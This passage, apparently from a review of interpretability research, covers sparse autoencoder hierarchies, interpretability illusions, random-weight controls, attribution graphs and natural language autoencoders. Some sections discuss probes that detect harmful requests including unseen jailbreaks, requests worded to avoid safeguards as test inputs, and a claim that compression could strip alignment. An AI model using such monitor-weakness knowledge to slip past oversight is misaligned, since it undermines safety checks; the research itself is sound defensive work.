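Shen and colleagues froze everything and tested samples of the links on new text. They checked whether each link still held, whether the child still added information, and whether a language model judged the link sensible from the latents' descriptions, without being told which method had produced it. The first three columns of percentages below cover absorption and two of the tests on single-parent links, and the last column covers all links.

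| Method | Absorption | Link holds on new text | Link makes sense | Passes all three tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph SAE | 9.2% | 99.8% | 76.9% | 69.6% |
| HSAE | 10.2% | 92.9% | 56.9% | 51.1% |
| Ordinary SAE, links added later | 51.4% | 71.5% | 69.1% | 40.6% |
| Matryoshka, links added later | 12.7% | 60.4% | 30.4% | 25.4% |
| Tree SAE | 5.1% | 24.6% | 23.3% | 18.8% |

Tree SAE had the least absorption but also the least reliable links, so a low absorption rate does not mean that a hierarchy is correct. Cao and colleagues reported better results for Tree SAE, but they used a different model and a different test.

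The graph method's near-perfect score on new text is less impressive because the method selects and trains for properties similar to those the score measures. The judgment of meaning is a more independent test. On that test, the graph method beat an ordinary SAE with links added afterward by only 8 percentage points for single parents, but by 17 for multiple parents.

Shen and colleagues also intervened on the model by removing or adding the contributions of individual latents. For each letter, they used the latent that best detected words starting with it. Removing that latent's contribution lowered the model's score for the right letter by 3.91 on average, compared with 3.23 for an ordinary SAE. This is evidence that the individual latents affect behavior, but it does not test the links between them. Researchers could test those links by removing a parent's contribution only on tokens where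 the child is active, and checking whether the model loses the broad property but keeps the specific one.

### Consistency across examples

Jin and colleagues instead use a consistency penalty, which needs no levels or links. It is meant to keep broad and narrow latents from taking over each other's roles. The penalty for each latent is the square root of the sum of its squared strengths across a batch of tokens. Suppose a feature has strength 1 on 100 tokens. If one latent represents it, the penalty is √100, or 10. If two latents split the tokens equally, their penalties add up to 2√50, or about 14. The ordinary L1 penalty is 100 in both cases.

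The new penalty also reverses the preference for absorption. Take 90 words like "sand" and 10 occurrences of "short":

| Penalty | Separate latents | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 110 | 104 |
| Consistency, before weighting | 13.2 | 14.0 |

Applying this penalty to every pair would merge unrelated features, so Jin and colleagues compare each latent only with its nearest neighbor in direction. They multiply the penalty by the square of the pair's cosine similarity, which makes it zero for perpendicular latents. The method assumes that latents with similar directions are usually fragments of one feature. They acknowledge that it may suppress distinct features with moderately similar directions, which is a real risk if sibling features in a hierarchy overlap.

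Five SAEs of each design were trained on Gemma-2-2B, with 100 latents active on average. Ort is an SAE trained with a direct penalty on similar directions. The prediction score measures how well the model's output probabilities are preserved when the reconstruction replaces the original activity.

| Design | Absorption | Average similarity to nearest latent | Prediction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 0.333 | 0.962 |
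| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.187 | 0.960 |
| Ort | 0.082 | 0.104 | 0.962 |
| Consistency penalty | 0.066 | 0.099 | 0.963 |

Jin and colleagues' figures show that Matryoshka achieved the best absorption in this comparison, although they write that their method did. Matryoshka was also ahead on Llama-3-8B, by 0.035 to 0.041, while the consistency penalty did better on Qwen3-8B. The penalty's main advantage is reducing absorption without Matryoshka's loss in reconstruction, although that loss was small here.

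The penalty had a mixed effect on control. In SAEBench's tests of removing one concept while sparing others, it did better than BatchTopK and about as well as Matryoshka. It did no better than BatchTopK on another test, which changes one attribute of an entity, such as a city's country, and checks that the other attributes stay the same.

### When two methods find the same order

Matryoshka and matching-pursuit SAEs work differently, but both tend to put broad features before narrow ones. This order may come from the methods rather than the network, because both favor whatever explains the most variance. A small Matryoshka dictionary has to reduce the squared error as much as it can with few latents, and matching pursuit always picks the latent that reduces it most.

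Agreement between matching pursuit and a Matryoshka SAE may be weak evidence of which features affect the network's behavior. In the layer with three yes/no facts, A, B and C have strengths of 2, 1 and 0.2. Matching pursuit would pick them in that order on nearly every input, and a Matryoshka SAE would put A in its smallest dictionary. The two methods would agree almost perfectly even if the network's behavior depended only on C.

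The artificial hierarchies can't show whether matching pursuit follows the hierarchy, because their broad features also explain the most variance. In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, a child appears on a fifth of the inputs that contain its parent, with the same average strength, so the parent accounts for about five times as much squared activity as each child. If researchers tripled the children's strength, each child would account for 1.8 times as much as its parent. Matching pursuit would then tend to pick the child first wherever it appeared, while a method that followed the hierarchy would still start with the parent.

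On a real network, where nobody knows the hierarchy, researchers could rescale the recorded activity before training the SAEs. Stretching fact C's direction by a factor of 20 gives it a strength of 4, so both methods would put it first, although the network hasn't changed. If two methods both changed their order after such a rescaling but still agreed with each other, the agreement would come from their shared objective. If the original order stayed the same across a wide range of rescalings, the size of the activity could not explain it.

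Bussmann and colleagues found that absorption increased when they gave the smaller dictionaries less weight in training, so the training objective affects the result. The hierarchy may still be present in the network, since a method may need the right objective to find it.

Latents can also be ranked by their estimated effect on the model's next-token error instead of by variance. Martin-Linares and Ling multiplied each latent's strength by the rate at which that error changes along the latent's direction. They kept the latents that accounted for 90 percent of the total score, retrained the rest of the SAE and repeated the process seven times. The last two selections shared a core of 197 latents.

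This moves away from ranking by variance, but it is not a clean test. The candidates came only from the smallest nested dictionary and the previous core, so a latent with low variance had little chance of being considered. The method also copied the selected latents' encoder directions into the next run and froze them, so their survival does not show that independent training would find them again. Because the score is the 99th percentile over sampled tokens, a latent active on fewer than one token in a hundred scores zero, no matter how large its effect is when it fires.

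An order that stays the same after rescaling might still only reflect how often features occur. To test whether the network uses the order, researchers would have to remove broad and narrow latents in turn, matching the amount of squared activity removed. If the network does use it, removing an "animal" latent should make the model worse at telling animals from other things, while removing a "dog" latent should mostly make the model confuse dogs with other animals.

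## Do simplified versions of a network behave like the original?

The most direct way to check a simplified description is to replace a layer's activity with the simplified version, run the later layers on it, and compare the output with the original network's. Measures of reconstruction error and readability don't replace this check. Deshpande's modified SAEs kept more signals readable but did worse when GPT-2's later layers ran on their reconstructions. The comparison should also cover inputs unlike those used to build the description, because people mostly want a description so they can predict what a network will do in new situations.

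### A summary that works only on familiar inputs

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, ran this check on small transformers that complete strings of nested brackets. After "([{}", for example, the only closing bracket that can come next is "]". The language had 20 types of bracket and, in training, at most 10 levels of nesting. Each transformer had two layers with one attention head each, represented each position with 32 numbers, and was trained on 200,000 strings. They scored only closing brackets at least 10 positions after their partners, so a transformer could not succeed by looking only at the last few symbols.

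The transformers were tested on three kinds of string. The first kind had patterns of opening and closing seen in training, but with different bracket types. For example, "([])" and "{()}" share a pattern. The second had new patterns, and the third had deeper nesting, up to 20 levels. The transformers were perfect on the first kind, nearly perfect on the second and about 75 percent accurate on the third.

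The first layer works out how deeply nested each position is, and the second looks for the most recent bracket at the current depth. The second layer's attention head computes a list of numbers called a query for the current position and another called a key for each earlier position, then gives the most weight to the positions whose keys best match the query. Friedman and colleagues tried three simplifications of this head. The first kept only the strongest few directions among the keys and queries, using singular value decomposition (SVD), a close relative of PCA. The second grouped the keys and queries into clusters and replaced each one with the center of its cluster. The third left the keys and queries unchanged but put all the weight on the best match, which is known as one-hot attention.

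Four directions were enough to match the original's prediction nearly every time on familiar patterns, but the four-direction version often disagreed with the original on new patterns, as did the clustered version. An interpreter who tested only familiar patterns would conclude that four numbers explain how the head works, and would then expect the transformer to fail on new patterns that it handles almost perfectly.

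The strongest directions seem to carry coarse information, such as whether the depth is odd or even, which separates depth 4 from depth 5 but not from depth 6. A simplified version that kept eight directions made much the same mistakes as the original at shallow depths, where both sometimes attended to a bracket two levels too high or too low. At depths 11 and 12, which were deeper than any in training, the original often succeeded where the simplified version failed.

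One-hot attention matched the original on both familiar and new patterns, but was slightly more accurate on deeper strings. At these depths, the original often gives the right bracket the most weight but spreads too much over the others. For example, if the right bracket gets 40 percent of the weight and three brackets of one wrong type get 20 percent each, the wrong type has more weight in total. One-hot attention avoids this error by putting all the weight on the right bracket. A simplified version that gives better answers is still unfaithful, because it is right where the network is wrong. Researchers should therefore compare the two versions' answers one by one instead of comparing their accuracy.

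Friedman and colleagues suggest that fitting the simplification to more varied data would close some of these gaps. Others would remain, because one-hot attention is not fitted to any data and still failed on deep strings. Even with more data, a method that keeps only the strongest directions would drop a weakly represented feature, like fact C in the layer with three yes/no facts.

### Gaps that an average can hide

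To see whether the problem extends beyond brackets, Friedman and colleagues trained larger transformers, with four layers of four heads, to predict the next character in Java functions. They simplified one head at a time and counted how often the prediction stayed the same on characters that the original predicted correctly. Agreement was consistently higher on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, which were not in the training data. It was not visibly lower on more deeply nested Java, perhaps because real code contains other clues to which bracket comes next.

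The gap between languages was small when the transformer was predicting spaces or Java's reserved words, and larger when it was predicting closing brackets or names that had appeared earlier in the function. Simplifying one head from 64 dimensions to 16 reduced agreement on repeated names to 75 percent in Java and as low as 61 percent in an unseen language. This head appears to be an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what followed it. Copying needs an exact match, while a space is easy to predict from several local clues. An average over all characters would have hidden most of this failure.

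Neuroscientists have had a similar problem with the retina. For a long time they tested it with simple bars and grids, but experiments with bars alone could not have revealed that some of its cells respond only when an object moves differently from its background.

These transformers were small, and Friedman and colleagues simplified only one component at a time. They point out that interpretations often cover whole circuits, and that simplifying a circuit all at once might produce larger gaps.

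### Small weights that matter

A method can discard detail in the wrong order in larger language models, too. *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) examines the weight matrices of BERT, Pythia and Llama. A weight matrix stretches activity by different amounts in different directions, and its singular values are those amounts. People who compress a model often delete the directions with the smallest singular values, assuming that those directions have little effect.

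Random matrix theory gives a reason to doubt this. The singular values of a large random matrix lie between

s(1 − √r) and s(1 + √r),

where s sets the overall size and r is the matrix's shorter side divided by its longer one. If the matrix is square, r is 1 and the range starts at zero, so very small values are what chance would produce. If one side is four times as long as the other, the range is 0.5s to 1.5s. A value below 0.5s then suggests that training has deliberately reduced the stretch in that direction. Many transformers have matrices of this shape in their MLP blocks, which process each position separately by expanding its activity and then compressing it again.

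Staats and colleagues found singular values both above and below the random range in several of these matrices. The corresponding directions tended to align with the main directions in which the layer's activity varies. The researchers then deleted a tenth of the singular values at a time from all of Pythia's matrices of a given type and measured how well the model still predicted text. Deleting the largest tenth always made predictions much worse. In the matrices that expand and compress activity, deleting the smallest tenth harmed predictions more than deleting a tenth from the middle. An interpreter who works down from the largest value in these matrices will therefore reach some of the important directions last.

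Fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task, seems to make the smallest singular values more important. When Staats and colleagues deleted the smallest tenth from BERT and then fine-tuned it to answer yes/no questions, its accuracy was within the normal variation between runs. When they fine-tuned first and deleted afterwards, accuracy dropped sharply. This helps explain why two earlier studies disagreed. One fine-tuned its models before deleting anything and found small singular values essential, while the other did not fine-tune and found that models improved without them.

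Staats and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning works mainly through the smallest directions, and they warn that compressing an aligned model could remove its alignment. The experiment supports the warning better than the conclusion. A model can learn to do without directions deleted before fine-tuning, but it has no chance to adapt if they are deleted afterwards. The researchers could separate the two explanations by undoing only the changes fine-tuning made along the smallest directions, instead of deleting those directions. They also tested question answering, not alignment, so the warning remains an extrapolation.

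### What sparse autoencoders fail to rebuild

An SAE's reconstruction always leaves out part of the activity, and this error need not be noise. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied it in two sizes of Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. A linear map from the original activity predicted between 15 and 72 percent of the variation in the error, depending on the SAE. A second map typically predicted 70 to 95 percent of the variation in the error's squared size. Large and small SAEs also reconstructed the same words poorly.

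If an SAE's only flaw were missing latents for some features, a linear map should predict the resulting error, because each missing feature has its own direction in the activity. Engels and colleagues therefore split the error into the part that a linear map can predict and the rest, which they call nonlinear error. With about 60 latents active at a time, the predictable part shrank as the dictionary grew, as it should if larger dictionaries pick up missing features. But the nonlinear error stayed about the same across dictionaries of very different sizes in the middle layers of both Gemma models, and fell somewhat in other layers. A better, slower way of choosing latents reduced the total error by 3 to 5 percent but barely changed the nonlinear part.

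Engels and colleagues tested whether the nonlinear error affects the model's output by inserting reconstructions into the larger Gemma model and adding back one part of the error at a time. Each part restored the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size, so the nonlinear part does affect the output. The nonlinear part is also harder to interpret. A new SAE trained on it left 59 percent of its variance unexplained, compared with 54 percent for one trained on the predictable part, and language models had more trouble describing the first SAE's latents.

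This complicates the search for a network's implicit cutoff. Reconstruction error may level off as the dictionary grows because what remains does not take the form that an SAE can learn, so a plateau does not show that the SAE has found everything the network represents.

Measuring how much the missing part matters also requires a suitable comparison. Engels and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Wes Gurnee that SAE errors hurt a model's predictions more than random changes of the same size. Two later studies instead compared SAE errors with changes in the direction of the difference between two real activity patterns, and found that the errors were no more harmful. Random changes seem to harm predictions less than naturally occurring kinds of change do. Testing with random noise can therefore make a description's errors look unusually harmful, or make the discarded details look safer to ignore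 than they are.

### When an intervention creates the effect it measures

An interpreter who finds a direction that seems to carry some variable can test it with an interchange intervention on that direction alone. They change the network's activity along the direction on the base input to match its activity on the source input, and leave the rest as it was. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that this intervention can have the expected effect on the output even if the network does not normally use the direction.

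The simplest example is a network with three hidden numbers that outputs its input, x. It sets h₁ and h₃ to x and h₂ to zero, then outputs 2h₂ + h₃. In normal use, h₃ determines the output, h₁ doesn't affect it, and h₂ could affect it but is always zero.

| | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, x = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Source, x = 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Base after matching the source along h₃ | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
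| Base after matching the source along h₁ + h₂ | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Both interventions make the network output 5. The second works by using the difference in h₁ to switch on h₂, a path that is dormant when the network runs normally.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small, on the recipient-naming test. Given "After Anna and Paul sat down, Paul handed the menu to", the model should answer "Anna". Earlier research had found that attention heads in the middle layers pass on whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this information to pick the other name. An MLP block between them played almost no part. The block has 3,072 hidden numbers but only 768 outputs, so at least three-quarters of its hidden dimensions cannot affect anything downstream.

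The researchers searched for the direction that best carried the name's position, first within this block and then in the running total to which every layer of the model adds its results. They measured how much each intervention reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of 100 percent eliminates the preference, and a larger reduction tends to shift it to the wrong name.

| What the intervention changed | Loss of preference | Answers flipped |
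|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP block | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that later weights ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction in the main activity | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that later weights ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The direction in the MLP block loses most of its effect without the component that should not affect the model's output, while the direction in the residual stream keeps nearly all of its effect. Makelov and colleagues call the MLP direction an illusion and the residual stream direction faithful.

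Some of the researchers who had developed this way of searching for directions disagreed. Their main objection, in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), is that the same test would reject h₃ in the three-number network, which both sides consider a good explanation. Part of the h₃ direction also has no effect on the output, because raising h₃ by 2 while lowering h₂ by 1 changes nothing. They calculate that without that part, the intervention moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, which is 20 percent of its original effect.

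The figure of 20 percent depends on whether the direction's length is restored after part of it is removed. Removing part of a direction shortens it, and Wu and colleagues do not restore the length, although Makelov and colleagues define the intervention for directions of length 1. Wu and colleagues write that restoring the length would strengthen their case, but the intervention along h₃ would then give the full 5. The intervention along h₁ + h₂ would also give 5, because the network's output is a single number and removing the irrelevant part turns both directions into the same one. If the length is not restored, h₁ + h₂ keeps 40 percent of its effect, twice as much as h₃. Either way, the test cannot identify the good explanation in this network, which supports Wu and colleagues' broader point.

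They also object to measuring preference. If a model's probability for the right name falls from 50.5 to 50.25 percent, half of its preference has gone, but its answer is the same. When they repeated the GPT-2 experiment, intervening in the main activity flipped about 70 percent of answers, and intervening in the MLP block flipped 4 percent. In their view, 4 percent means that the search found nothing. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often contribute to one signal, so a component that reliably removes half the preference is important even if it cannot flip the answer alone. The third objection is that, in an experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues fitted a direction to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may only return the source's answer, and it probably would not work for other facts.

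The two groups got nearly the same numbers for GPT-2 and agree that the name's position is mostly in the main activity. Makelov and colleagues showed that a successful intervention does not prove that a network normally uses the direction in question. Wu and colleagues showed that a direction can be a good explanation even if part of it has no downstream effect, and they see dormant paths as facts about the network's geometry that are worth discovering. That view is reasonable for someone who wants to control a model, but someone who wants to know how it normally reaches its answers needs more evidence. The first row of the table provides some with little effort. If replacing the whole block has no effect but replacing one direction inside it has a large one, the second intervention has probably separated things that normally cancel, or switched on something that is normally off.

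### Random networks as a control

A description of a trained network should capture something the network learned in training. To check this, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of them with random weights. A language model described each latent from examples. It then judged, from the description alone, whether the latent had fired on the marked words in a text.

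In the largest model, latents from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained model. Reconstruction quality was often similar too. In the smallest model, the random copies did noticeably worse, which matches an earlier study that found a clear difference in one-layer transformers. Scores fell to chance only in a control that gave every occurrence of a word a new random pattern, which removed any link between the activity and the text.

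This is probably because even a random network gives each word its own pattern of activity and passes that pattern to later layers. A latent that fires on one word is easy to describe, whether or not the network can do anything with that word. Random layers may also make activity easier to rebuild from a few latents. Heap and colleagues saw signs of this in small simulations but did not determine how much it contributes.

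Latents became more abstract from layer to layer only in the trained models, where those in later layers fired on a wider range of words. In the random copies, latents stayed tied to one word or a few. Heap and colleagues therefore claim that the usual scores fail to show what SAEs learn from trained models, not that SAEs learn nothing from them. Agreement between random seeds may be a better test, since the stable latents that Gerasimov and colleagues found in GPT-2 largely disappeared when its weights were random.

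In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized parts of the SAE and left the trained network unchanged. They worked mainly with Gemma-2-2B and SAEs of 73,728 latents. In one version, each latent's direction had to stay close to its random starting point, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. This SAE explained 79 percent of the variance, compared with 85 percent for a normal one. Its latents were almost as easy to describe (0.88 against 0.90), and it did equally well at changing one fact about a city without changing others.

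A similarity of 0.8 leaves considerable room for learning, because such a direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to its starting point. Two random directions in this layer typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The versions with completely random parts are a stricter control, and they did worse on most tests. SAEs with fixed random directions explained 58 percent of the variance and scored at most 0.62 on editing facts, while normal SAEs scored 0.72 to 0.74. But they matched the normal SAEs, at 0.70, at recognizing a property of a text from a single latent. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, one will often fit the property by chance.

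Korznikov and colleagues also generated artificial activity from 3,200 known features, of which 20 were active on average. When all the features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered nearly all of them. Three other designs explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, and one found only 3. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the others 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them common ones.

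### A procedure for checking a description

Together, these studies suggest six checks, each of which can catch a mistake that the others may miss.

| Step | Mistake it can catch |
|---|---|
| Fix the observable, the error budget and the range of inputs in advance | Picking whichever measure favors the description |
| Vary the cutoff | Ranking important details near the bottom |
| Put the simplified version back and compare answers | Rebuilding the activity well but losing what later layers use |
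| Disturb the discarded part | Treating a detail as harmless when it can still change the observable |
| Change the kind of input | Fitting the description to familiar cases |
| Repeat the analysis with random weights | Crediting training with structure that comes from the text or the method |

The claim discussed earlier is that twelve directions predict whether a chatbot refuses a request, with at most one error in a hundred. An interpreter who makes this claim first has to decide whether an error means a changed answer or a changed probability, because the dispute over GPT-2 shows that the two measures can give very different results. To be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 1 percent, they need about 300 randomly chosen requests with no mismatches. They need another 300 for each kind of request that they want to make a separate claim about.

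An interpreter who varies the cutoff by keeping the top six directions, then twelve, then twenty-four should also delete groups from the middle and bottom of the ranking, as Staats and colleagues did. If deleting a low-ranked group changes the observable more than deleting a higher-ranked one, the ranking is wrong for that observable.

Putting the twelve directions back into the chatbot tests the answer with the rest of the activity fixed at only one setting, usually zero or the average. Separation of scales requires the answer to stay the same at other settings too. The interpreter can roughly test this by keeping the twelve directions from one request and taking the rest of the activity from another, which is more realistic than adding random noise. If the answer changes, the discarded part may matter, but the mixture may also have created a pattern that never occurs naturally or activated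 a dormant path. To check for this, the interpreter can mix only requests that are similar along the twelve directions. If the answer never changes, that is good evidence, though not proof, that the scales are separate.

The new inputs should reflect how people will use the description. For refusals, these might include other languages, longer conversations and requests worded to avoid the safeguards. The interpreter should report results for each kind of input separately, since a failure like the one on repeated names can disappear in an average.

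The control needs adapting because a chatbot with random weights produces nonsense and has no refusals to compare. The interpreter can still use the random chatbot to check whether the descriptions of the twelve directions would sound equally convincing without training. For the behavioral tests, the interpreter can use the trained chatbot and replace the twelve directions with twelve random ones. If they chose the originals from a large dictionary, they can instead use the best twelve from a large random set.

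Finally, the results may apply to only one training run. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that most studies of circuits examine a single model, often at a single moment in its training. They also note that researchers who average over random seeds treat differences between seeds as noise. Averaging makes sense for a claim about how chatbots of this kind learn to refuse, but a company that wants to monitor one particular chatbot needs to know how it differs from the others.

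## Choosing a scale in studies of large production models

Companies that sell access to language models can't test the models on every input or compare them with a known algorithm, but they still have to choose a scale at which to study them. Anthropic's interpretability team has described its Claude models at several scales, from single features to whole paragraphs of text, and has had to find a way to check each kind of description.

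### Ten features or one curve

Old emails, source code and court rulings often have a fixed line width. To continue such a text, a model has to predict where each line ends, although it receives tokens without their character counts. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, does this in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025). In one of their prompts, lines hold up to 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters with its space and period, so the model should start a new line.

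In a dictionary of 10 million features learned from the model's activity, the researchers found ten that track the number of characters so far in the line. Each fires over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55, and the ranges get wider as the line gets longer. For most counts, two of these features are active, and their strengths together indicate the count.

The researchers also averaged the model's activity at each count from 1 to 150. Six directions captured 95 percent of the variance among these averages, and in those six dimensions the 150 points formed a single twisting curve. When the researchers rebuilt the activity from the ten features alone, the result followed this curve closely, with slight kinks, so the feature and curve descriptions largely agree.

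A single direction would be a poor way to store the count, although it would be an even simpler description and a linear fit to the activity after an early layer explained 98.5 percent of the variance in the count. To keep neighboring counts a fixed distance apart on a straight line, the model would need far stronger activity for 150 than for 1. A curve that bends through several dimensions can keep neighboring counts apart with activity of about the same strength for every count.

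To test whether the model uses the six dimensions, Gurnee and colleagues first set the activity along them to zero in one early layer. This had a large effect on the model's predictions only when the next token was a line break. They then changed the count that the model perceived at the end of the "aluminum" prompt. If a is the activity and μ₄₂ and μ꜀ are the averages for 42 characters and for some other count c, the new activity is

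a − μ₄₂ + μ꜀.

Making this change within the six dimensions alone altered whether the model broke the line. Both descriptions fit inside those dimensions, so the experiments support them equally. Which one to use depends on what someone wants to understand.

The curve makes it much easier to see how the model detects that a line is nearly full. In terms of features, this step is a long list of interactions between count features and width features. In terms of geometry, the model stores the line width on a second curve, and an attention head rotates one curve to line up with the other at a slight offset. The head then attends strongly to the previous line break when the count is just below the width. One head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model combines several with different offsets. After finding the first head, the researchers correctly predicted from the geometry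 that there would be others.

The features were more useful for finding the mechanism. The researchers first trained probes without them and made little progress, partly because they didn't know that the model tracks line width separately from the current count. A curve also requires a variable that people can measure and put in order. For the parts of the task that involve meaning, such as choosing the next word, the researchers relied on features alone. They say that a description that stops at the features may be true but is needlessly complicated, a problem they call a "complexity tax".

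Dictionaries of different sizes divided the character count into similar ranges, so a larger dictionary did not simply cut the curve into smaller pieces. Some features still split. Three features covered roughly 20 to 45 characters. One fired at every line width, another mainly in wide lines, and the third mainly when the line was almost full.

The researchers also used their account to make the model fail. They noticed that some of the counting heads respond to "@@", which marks positions in records of changes to code. When they inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the line's length, it interfered with these heads and disrupted the line break. Most of the 180 two-character sequences they tried had only a moderate effect, and most of those with a large effect resembled code. This is good evidence for the account, because the account led the researchers to an error in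 the model's output that ordinary text would not have revealed.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* covers one simple task that the model performs well. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeats the setup on open models and finds that model size alone does not determine how well a model breaks lines. It also identifies cases where automatic descriptions of position features are wrong. Gurnee and colleagues had a similar problem with dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to line breaks. They could tell these features apart only after testing them on text with controlled line widths.

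### Grouping features in attribution graphs

Gurnee and colleagues found their features with an attribution graph, a method Anthropic introduced in March 2025 in two papers on its Transformer Circuits Thread. A graph traces how a model responds to one prompt. Its nodes include the active features, and its arrows show estimates of how strongly each feature affects other features and the output. The features don't capture all of the model's activity, so the graph represents the rest as error nodes, which can affect the output but have no description. Researchers usually group related features by hand into larger nodes because the full graph is too complicated to read.

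In the line-break graph, features for the previous line's width and the current position activate features for the distance to the limit. These distance features combine with features for the planned word to predict a line break. This chain of a few steps is a much coarser description than the individual features.

Researchers test a grouping by intervening on the whole group. In one of the March 2025 papers, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph has a group of Texas features between "Dallas" and the answer, "Austin". When they replaced the activity of this group with that of a California group, the model answered "Sacramento".

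The swap shows that the group as a whole carries the state, but not that its members are interchangeable. For example, merging the three features for 20 to 45 characters would lose the signal that the line is almost full. An interpreter could test whether members are interchangeable by weakening one, strengthening another to compensate, and checking whether the output stays the same.

The graphs also leave much of the model unexplained. Each graph covers only one prompt, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. Error nodes at least show where the explanation is missing. Because Gurnee and colleagues had found their curves by hand, they called for methods that find simpler structure automatically.

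### Detecting harmful requests

Many practical tasks don't require a map of the model. For example, a company can detect harmful requests by training a linear probe on labeled examples. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared these probes with SAE latents on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They labeled a request harmful if the user wanted help with something harmful, whether or not the model refused.

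They trained the detectors on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others from different sources. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to get around a model's safeguards, and the test set used jailbreaks that were absent from the training set. The test set also contained harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to list synonyms for the key words in a dangerous question.

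Smith and colleagues expected SAEs to have an advantage on these shifted prompts because a detector that uses a few meaningful latents should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data. They scored each detector by the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on shifted ones. The best single latent could not fit the training data. A combination of about 20 latents fit the training data and did well on new prompts of the familiar kind, but was distinctly worse on shifted ones. Training the SAEs further on chats closed only about half of the gap between a single latent and the linear probe.

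The SAEs' reconstructions lacked some of the information. The table shows how much a linear probe's performance fell when it used the reconstructions instead of the original activity.

| SAE | Drop on familiar test prompts | Drop on shifted prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Further trained on chats | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The loss from using the reconstructions was 16 to 27 times as large on shifted prompts as on familiar ones. A test on familiar prompts alone would have suggested that the reconstructions kept almost all the information the probe needed.

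Smith and colleagues were not sure why the SAEs did worse. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the SAEs may have failed to learn the right concepts cleanly. A linear probe works in either case, because it can add up small contributions from anywhere in the model's activity. For the same reason, its success doesn't show that the model has a single concept of harmful intent, or that the information affects whether the model refuses.

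The comparison was somewhat unfair to the SAEs, because the linear probe benefited from training data that the researchers had cleaned up with an SAE's help. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless training examples contained questions, so a detector could have succeeded by relying on punctuation. The researchers removed this and other formatting differences before training either kind of detector.

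However, finding such patterns may not require an SAE. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) got similar results with simpler methods. SAE probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary probes did not consistently improve results. Smith and colleagues also discuss a study by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, which found that SAEs were slightly better at detecting the misuse of biology. That study took each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, which helps when the evidence is spread out. Smith and colleagues suspect that a probe with its own attention mechanism would do as well.

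Google DeepMind's team deprioritized SAE research after these results but kept SAEs as one of its tools. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described the team's wider shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress on them.

### A case for single neurons

In the fall of 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire argued that researchers had given up on individual neurons too early. *I Can See Everything* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata as saying that most neurons in large language models have one central meaning. In a preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activity separately and estimated that about 90 percent of these halves have one main function. Cammarata thinks that neurons with several apparent meanings usually group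 things the network treats as similar. In this view, a neuron that seemed to respond to both cats and cars was detecting a V shape.

Goodfire also tested how much of the neurons' activity a model needs. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that removing the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 percent. This suggests that few neurons matter at a time, at least on average. Even if every neuron has a clear meaning, a list of all of them would be a very fine-grained description, and someone would still have to group the neurons to explain a whole behavior.

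### Translating activity into text

A description in ordinary language doesn't need a fixed dictionary. Early tools for producing these descriptions, such as *LatentQA*, trained a language model to answer questions about another model's activity, using examples whose answers the researchers could work out. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for known answers.

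A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both adapted from the one under study. The verbalizer receives the activity h at one token and writes a text z of up to a few hundred words. The reconstructor reads only the text and tries to rebuild the activity. Training minimizes the average of

‖h − R(z)‖²,

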